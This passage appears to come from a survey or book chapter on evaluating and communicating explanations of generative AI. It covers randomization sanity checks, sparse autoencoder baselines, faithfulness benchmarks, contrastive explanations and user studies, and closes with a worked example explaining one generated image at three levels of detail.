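Weather models are an intermediate case, because they predict whole maps of the atmosphere. *GeoXplain* (2026) applies the test to the Aurora model, randomizing it gradually from the output back to the input, and reports that the attribution maps depend on the learned weights. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) randomizes another Earth-system model with five seeds and finds that the random models' explanations resemble one another more than they resemble the trained model's.

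The result also depends on how the analyst measures resemblance. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which studies an image classifier, two measures gave opposite results for one kind of map. After randomization, the cosine similarity was still 0.963, which suggests failure, but the overlap between the top 10% of patches fell to 0.109, about what chance would give. Smooth maps with no negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity regardless of what they show.

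On language models, the test exposed a weakness in how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on versions with random weights. Another language model described each feature, and the researchers scored each description by how well that model could use it to pick out the tokens that activated the feature. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was clearer for the smallest models.

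The features still differed. Those in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. A feature labeled "rabbit" may therefore just detect the word. In the rhyming experiment described earlier, the evidence for planning comes from what happened when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed or inserted the feature, not from its label.

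Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. Their baselines scored nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders:

| Measure | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activity reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
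| Changing one fact by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of the most successful baselines was only partly random, because each concept vector could move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. A vector that starts at right angles to a real feature can still turn until its similarity to that feature is 0.6, so some of the baseline's success may come from learning.

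In another experiment, they avoided this problem by building artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a network uses.

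Probes need the same comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns it into a statistical test:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (number of random networks + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In one experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activity of Pythia-160M. Probes explained about 45% of the variation using only the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. They still explained about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, but anyone comparing them only with guessing would have credited the layers with information that was already in their input. Guessing is also too weak a baseline for image generators. *SAeUron* (2025) reports that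 even randomly chosen autoencoder features identified objects in a diffusion model far better than guessing did.

Passing a randomization test is necessary but not sufficient, because even a meaningless formula based on the weights would produce different scores when the weights change.

### Predicting a new result

An explanation should also predict the result of an experiment that the analyst hasn't yet run. The analyst writes down the expected result, including its rough size, and then makes a different kind of change from those used to produce the explanation. Replacing the Texas features with California features, which made the model write "Sacramento", was such a test. For an explanation based on training data, the equivalent test is to retrain the model without the examples in question.

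Several explanations can fit the results of one kind of intervention, so it matters to try another kind. Suppose two internal nodes, A and B, both switch on when the prompt contains a certain word, and the output appears if either is on. Disabling just one of them doesn't remove the output, because the other is enough to produce it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this case to show that "only A matters", "only B matters" and "both matter" can fit equally well. Switching on A when the word is absent makes the output appear, which rules out "only B matters". The same test on B rules out "only A matters".

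The same test can apply to a model's explanations of its own answers. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) has a model answer a question with the help of outside information and then list what influenced its answer. The paper compares this list with the measured influence of each piece of information. It counts omissions and false attributions separately, so a model that always claims an influence, or never does, scores 0.50, the same as random guessing.

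Some scores called "faithfulness" involve no intervention. *Explainability in Generative Medical Diffusion Models* (Dey and Saikia, 2026) explains generated breast scans by their resemblance to prototypes, which are typical patches from real scans. Its score multiplies each prototype's share of the total resemblance by its correlation with the scan and averages the results. The best of three methods scored 0.1534 and the worst 0.0965. But two generators that made the same scan in different ways would get the same score. Because the shares add up to one, the score also can't exceed one divided by the number of prototypes, so it isn't comparable between methods that use different numbers of prototypes.

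### When methods agree or disagree

Agreement between two methods is weak evidence that an explanation is true if both rely on the same assumption. For example, leave-one-out and replacing one sentence at a time with neutral text both miss a fact that a document states twice, because both rely on the assumption that changing an important sentence by itself will affect the output. Removing sentences in groups would be a better check on either method.

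Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the experiment described earlier, Nguyen got different rankings of the prompt tokens depending on whether the model's own tokens could also receive credit, because the two rankings are answers to different questions. Nguyen's rule for testing such scores is to perturb only the parts that could receive credit, hold fixed what the method held fixed, and measure the same number that the method explained.

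Tests of faithfulness can disagree for the same reason. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) distinguishes whether the model's computation runs through an explanation from whether removing the explanation lowers the model's score. An explanation can meet one of these standards and not the other. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two faithfulness measures disagreed on 48.3% of written explanations for a set of commonsense questions, averaged over four models, which is about as often as two coin flips would disagree. An analyst who reports that an explanation passed a faithfulness test therefore needs to say which test was used.

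### Benchmarks

In 2024, Amara and colleagues knew of no comprehensive benchmark for explanations of generated text. Researchers have since published several partial benchmarks, whose results depend heavily on how each benchmark scores the methods.

Two common measures, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, use attribution scores as probabilities for removing or keeping each word, then record how much the model's next-token probabilities change. Suppose one method gives three words the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The rankings are identical, but when the scores set the chance of keeping a word, the first method keeps 80% of the words on average and the second keeps 20%. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) corrects this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same share.

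The Grad-ELLM paper then compared attention, several gradient methods and other methods on Llama and Mistral models. Its own method, Grad-ELLM, did well when the test removed important words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept only those words.

This casts some doubt on *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which reports that its method had the highest Soft-NC and Soft-NS scores for every model and task, usually followed by the earlier method ReAgent. Part of that lead could come from the size of HETA's attribution scores. The paper also has evidence from a separate test with distracting text, where gradient and attention methods scored below zero.

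*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven ways of detecting unfaithful written reasoning on more than 1,000 examples from four models. Unfaithful reasoning was harder to detect on questions that require specialist knowledge and with more advanced models. The detectors were scored against labels from two experts, who read the reasoning but did not run interventions. The experts counted gaps and contradictions among the signs of unfaithfulness, although a model can reach its answer by following a bad argument. They labeled the reasoning unfaithful for 52% of wrong answers but 23% of correct ones. A detector could therefore do fairly well by flagging bad arguments, without identifying what caused the answer.

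Benchmarks for tracing facts to training data have a similar shortcut. *DATE-LM* (2025) points out that in earlier benchmarks, the documents marked as correct often shared words with the output, so a simple text search scored highly. Its benchmark is designed to remove this advantage.

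## Giving people an account of generation they can understand

An explanation can pass all of these checks and still be useless to the person who asked for it. The extreme case is a complete log of a run, which is perfectly faithful and would let an analyst replay the run. But the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone adds 1,280 numbers at each of 64 positions at every step, or about 4 million over 50 steps, and nobody can tell from them why the picture shows a dog.

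How much of the log a person needs depends on the purpose of the explanation. *Explaining Artificial Intelligence Generation and Creativity* (Das and Varshney, 2022) lists several reasons for explaining creative AI: to create trust, to let people act, to give them a basis for evaluation, or for its own sake. It also distinguishes explaining how a system works from explaining what it produces. A person can learn how diffusion models work and still not know why a particular picture turned out as it did.

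### Why this and not that

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to one another. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes, and they usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another they had in mind, which Miller calls the *foil*.

A question is often easier to answer when it includes a foil, the alternative that didn't happen. *Explainable AI* (2017) credits this point to the philosopher Peter Lipton, who argued that the explainer needs to know only what made the difference between the two cases. Lipton's rule, which *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) calls the Difference Condition, is to cite a cause of the actual event that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. If someone asks why a generated dog is brown and not white, the word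 "brown" in the prompt meets this condition because the prompt has no matching word for white. The word "dog" doesn't meet it, even though there would be no brown dog without that word.

For a language model, the analyst can build the foil into the scalarizer. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) does this for single tokens. Take the sentence "Katherine can't help herself" with the foil "himself", and these invented probabilities:

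| Prompt | "herself" | "himself" | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| Without "help" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.39 |
| Without "Katherine" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

If the target is the log probability of "herself", "help" scores 0.69 and "Katherine" scores 0.47. If the target is instead compared with the foil, "help" scores zero and "Katherine" scores 1.39, because "help" makes both pronouns more likely and only "Katherine" makes one more likely than the other.

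*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports an objection from the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks traditional theories can deal with those that are. That dispute hardly affects the practical advice. Choosing the foil is a bigger problem, because a picture could have differed in countless ways, whereas a pronoun has one obvious alternative. If the person knows only that the picture looks wrong, the analyst can ask what they expected, or resample and offer the most common alternative as the foil.

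### Units, chance and prediction

An explanation should also use units that its reader recognizes, as LIME does. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (Liu, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 artists and hobbyists about learning to use image generators. Confusing terminology was the most common reason for avoiding tutorials, at 37% overall and 64.5% among people who seldom used digital tools in their art. But familiar units can still be the wrong ones. In the experiment with "a pool by a table", the effect of "table" reached the picture through the token for "pool", so a list of words and their regions would have been easy to read but false.

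People also need to know which details came from chance. Liu and colleagues watched 17 people use an image generator, and several blamed their own prompts when a picture disappointed them, without considering that another run might have turned out better. One said the AI "has tried its best to answer my instructions".

According to Miller's survey, statistics make poor explanations unless a cause accompanies them, so percentages alone are a poor answer for such people. With a generator, the analyst can point to the source of the chance. After saying that four pictures in ten have a leaf, the analyst can add that the leaf came from the starting noise and show the same prompt with different noise.

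An explanation should help its reader predict or change what the model does. *Simulatability* is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's behavior. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) distinguishes two tests of it. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and predict the model's output for a changed version of the input.

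*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) adds that a good explanation should be general, meaning that it applies to many other inputs, and precise, meaning that the predictions people draw from it are right. The explanation "The model uses the color you name" is very general but would be imprecise for Flux, which drew stop signs in the requested color only about a third of the time.

People can't realistically predict the exact output of a generator that samples, so they have to predict a property of the output or how often that property will appear. Doing this well doesn't prove that they understand the generator, because someone who has seen fifty pictures from a model may predict the next one well without knowing any of the causes.

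### A film of the denoising steps

An animation of an image emerging from noise shows the whole trajectory, and anyone can watch it. *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) presents an interactive web page built around such an animation. Visitors choose one of 13 prepared prompts, move through the steps with a slider, try different seeds, and compare two prompts that differ by a few words.

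Fifty-six people who knew little about AI tried the page and a popular blog post, and 44 preferred the page. On a five-point scale, they gave the page 4.25 for explaining the random seed (2.88 for the blog post) and 4.16 for explaining the effect of changing a prompt (2.86 for the blog post). The slider got 3.98, the second-lowest rating of the page's eight features. Short quizzes checked only that participants had used both tools. The study shows that people liked the page and felt they had learned from it, but it didn't test whether they could predict a picture.

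Dey and Saikia treat a display of the denoising process as an explanation in itself. They trained a diffusion model on 11,860 breast MRI scans and displayed the noise it predicted at successive steps. Anatomical outlines gradually appeared, and the predicted noise faded along tissue boundaries. They conclude that these frames give a visual understanding of how the model works.

I don't think the frames support this.

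All diffusion models form images gradually. The frames don't show why a scan has dense tissue in one place and not another, which features came from chance, or what would change the result. The outline of the breast is even less informative, because the network received a mask of the breast region along with the noise. Dey and Saikia did not vary the mask or the noise to see how the scan would change, and they did not test the frames on readers. The finished scans closely resemble real ones, which is evidence of their quality, but a model that worked differently could produce equally realistic scans.

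Two more runs would make the film much more useful. In the first, the analyst changes the mask and keeps the same noise, to see which structures depend on the mask. In the second, only the noise changes, so any details that differ are ones the mask did not determine.

Xiao and Legrady are more careful with their step-by-step attention maps. They warn that people may take the maps as proof of causation, so in their instructions they described the maps as summaries of attention and asked participants to cite the map or step behind each answer. Suggestions from the pilot included short automatic summaries, which suggests that viewers had to work out part of the explanation themselves.

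### A story written by the model

Written reasoning is much easier to follow than a film, but earlier experiments showed that it can omit a known influence. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can at least tell which sentences in the reasoning affected later ones. They took solutions to 15 simple arithmetic problems from two reasoning models, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence with greedy decoding. They counted the deleted sentence as an influence if the later sentence's meaning changed.

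Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions that asked them to pick the one influential sentence out of four. They could see what the model wrote without that sentence. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

The published example suggests a milder conclusion than the title. The later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". When that remark was deleted, the model began by considering what it should find first. The deletion may have changed only the order of the work, and a reader who chose the sentence that mentions 60 meters made a sensible guess about the content. The result is strong evidence that people can't see direct effects between sentences, but weaker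 evidence that they misjudge what led to the final answer.

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose a different kind of explanation in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*. Their "Explanatory AI" would explain to a nurse why a recommended dose makes medical sense instead of how the program arrived at it. They based the idea on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, and illustrated it with mock-ups. Such an explanation can help the nurse check the dose. But it would be the same whatever process had produced the recommendation, so it is a justification, and the system should label it as one.

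A short list of decisive steps, found by resampling, meets the criteria better. For the number 66666, the list needs only one step. At sentence 13, the model proposed converting the whole number to decimal, while in other rollouts it converted single digits and got the wrong answer. This account has a foil, uses a unit that people recognize, and lets a reader predict what would probably happen without the sentence.

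### What users ask for

Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, held nine workshops with 43 software engineers and other technical staff at one company. Participants saw code from a generative model and wrote down what they would want to know. Their questions fell into 11 categories. The largest category, with about 16% of the questions, was about what kind of input the system could take. The next largest were about what it could produce, how it worked in general, how well it performed, and how to get better results. Questions about why it had produced a particular output ranked seventh.

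That order may partly reflect the setting, since most engineers had little experience with such tools in 2022 and so asked about the basics. The "why" questions did fit Miller's account, because a surprising or suspicious result usually prompted them, and a question like "Why didn't my input work?" has an obvious foil, which is the input working.

Participants also wanted to see alternative outputs and learn why the model was uncertain about a line. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021) reports a similar wish among engineers who used a model to translate code. Alternative translations helped them understand why the system had flagged a passage as doubtful, and they then reviewed that passage more closely. They thought understanding how the model worked mattered less than reviewing and testing the code.

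When Sun and colleagues presented a display of attention weights, one engineer expected it to show which part of the input to change for a better result. This is a reasonable use for an explanation, but attention weights don't reliably identify which part to change. A display based on actual changes to the input would work better.

Users of image generators often misunderstand how the tools work. Of Liu and colleagues' 17 participants, ten said beforehand that they understood the tools. Yet five thought the system searched for images online and combined them, and another five thought it retrieved them from a collection. Nearly all said a simple illustrated guide helped. Average satisfaction was 3.91 out of 5 with the guide and 3.36 without it, though many still preferred to experiment because guidance might limit their creativity.

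The guide also gave people a ready-made explanation for their results. When one participant's picture didn't reflect the instruction to zoom in, she suggested that the model had prioritized other words, an idea she had learned from the guide. That may be true, but nobody tested it on her picture.

*Exploring Use and Perceptions of Generative AI Art Tools by Blind Artists* (2024) found that blind artists wanted to know what happens between the prompt and the picture, including the system's apparent artistic choices. When a detail came from the starting noise, an honest answer is that there was no artistic reason for it.

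Schneider draws two requirements from needs like these. Explanations should be interactive, because a picture has too many details to explain at once and the user has to choose among them. They should also help people verify the output. A user who can't check an explanation may reject a correct answer because it is explained badly, or accept a wrong answer because the explanation is persuasive.

### Whether explanations improve prediction

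Most trials with people used classifiers, and the results are discouraging. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, people rated a combination of several explanations among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions of the model's output. Participants in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) could edit examples and watch the model's predictions and explanations change. Afterward they predicted the model's output only slightly better than chance, and explanations made no difference. This was true even for linear models, which add up a weight for each word.

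In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people to work out which features an image classifier relied on, a task close to finding errors. Showing people images with the model's predictions worked better than concept-based explanations and about as well as counterfactual images. Explanations of a generated picture should likewise be tested against a gallery of pictures generated from the same prompt and from slightly different prompts.

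The trial in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* used GPT-2, an older language model. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence and chose which of two words the model had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary gradient method and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The paper reports the contrastive gain as significant, but each condition had only 800 answers, so a simple standard error for the difference is about 2.4 percentage points.

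GPT-2 had preferred the wrong word in half of the examples. On those, no method raised people's accuracy above 52.3%, about the level of guessing, so the explanations helped least when the model was wrong, which is when users most need them. Adding a foil to a method that deletes words raised the share of explanations that people called useful from 46.5% to 64.9%, but raised their accuracy only from 63.1% to 64.6%.

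Because trials with people are slow, researchers increasingly let models do the predicting. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared attributions put into words with explanations that the models wrote themselves. Three small models answered questions about short passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. No people took part in the predictions. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exact matches over 1,204 pairs of questions:

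| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence according to MExGen, in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and its top words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top words only | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Reason written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

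Whole sentences helped far more than isolated words, which supports the use of larger units. Fluency did not help. Reasoning written before the answer helped most, but much of that gain seems to have come from information about the passage. Llama's reasoning added 18.2 points on average when GPT-5-mini used it to predict the other two models, about three quarters of what it added for Llama itself. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, which nearly gave away the answer to the next question, about when that office was founded.

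In another test, Hong and Roth trained a small model to imitate the larger one, with or without its explanations. Only the reasoning written before the answer consistently helped the small model, so the advantage of the sentence template depends on how one measures it. They leave open how closely a model's predictions match people's.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also uses a model in place of people, and justifies this by the correlation between the model's results and people's ratings of usefulness. Since ratings did not reliably track accuracy in the trials above, that correlation is not enough to show that an explanation would help people predict anything.

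### When a shorter explanation becomes a false one

Schneider lists completeness and minimality together, meaning that an explanation should include every relevant factor and nothing else. For a long output, a complete explanation is too long to read, so some factors must be left out. Whether this does harm depends on how the effect is spread across the causes. If one sentence raises the probability of an answer by 50 percentage points and everything else adds 10, naming that sentence covers most of the effect. If 30 sentences add 2 points each, a list of three covers a tenth of the effect and falsely suggests that those three determined the answer.

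Grouping the causes of an output works better than listing fewer of them. For example, "The hint in the prompt gradually pushed the reasoning toward this answer" is short and faithful to the kind of influence that Macar and colleagues measured. Grouping also helps when a document states a fact twice. Naming only one of the sentences suggests that deleting it would change the output, while "the output depends on this fact, which appears in two places" takes only a few more words.

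Another reason to give some readers less detail is that they could exploit it. Schneider describes people who negotiated prices with a language model, asked it for its decision criteria, and then used the answer to get a better deal. An auditor may need such information even when a customer shouldn't have it. The auditor also needs what Schneider calls *lineage*, a record of the data, models and companies behind an output.

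### One picture explained at three lengths

Suppose someone enters "a red apple on a wooden table", one of Xiao and Legrady's prompts, and asks why the apple has a leaf. The foil is the same apple without a leaf. The settings below are also Xiao and Legrady's, but the leaf and all the results are invented. The user mainly wants to know how to get rid of it:

> The leaf came from the random noise that the program started with. You didn't mention a leaf in your prompt, and about four in ten pictures from this prompt have one. You can remove it by typing "leaf" in the box for things to avoid. The apple and the table should stay much the same.

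An auditor has to be able to check these statements, so the second account includes the tests and their limits:

> We used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 30 steps, guidance 7.0 and an Euler sampler that adds no noise after the start. Running the model again with the stored seed gives the same picture. With 100 other seeds, 38 pictures had a leaf, so the true rate is probably between 28% and 48%. Changing "red" to "green" gave 41 pictures with a leaf, a difference chance could easily produce. Adding "leaf" to the list of things to avoid reduced the number to 6 and removed the leaf from the user's picture. We used an image classifier to count the pictures with a leaf, and two people agreed with it on 97 of 100 pictures. We did not trace the leaf to training images.

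A developer who wants to change the model also needs to know when and where a change would work:

> The list of things to avoid replaces the empty prompt in the guidance calculation. It removes the leaf from this picture if we apply it from the first step, but has no visible effect if we start after step 12. The leaf first appears in the predicted final image at step 9, although the seed and the prompt had already determined it. One sparse autoencoder feature in the middle block responds to leaves. Switching it off for the first 12 steps removed the leaf from 27 of the 38 pictures that had one, while switching off random features of similar strength removed it from 3. The leaf remained in 11 pictures with the leaf feature off, so the model has at least one other way of producing it, which we have not found. The attention map for "apple" covers the leaf, but we don't count this as evidence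 that the word caused it.

A designer could test the user's version by asking people who have read it how many of the next ten pictures will have a leaf. The right answer is about four. For comparison, another group should answer the same question after seeing only a gallery of ten pictures from the same prompt.
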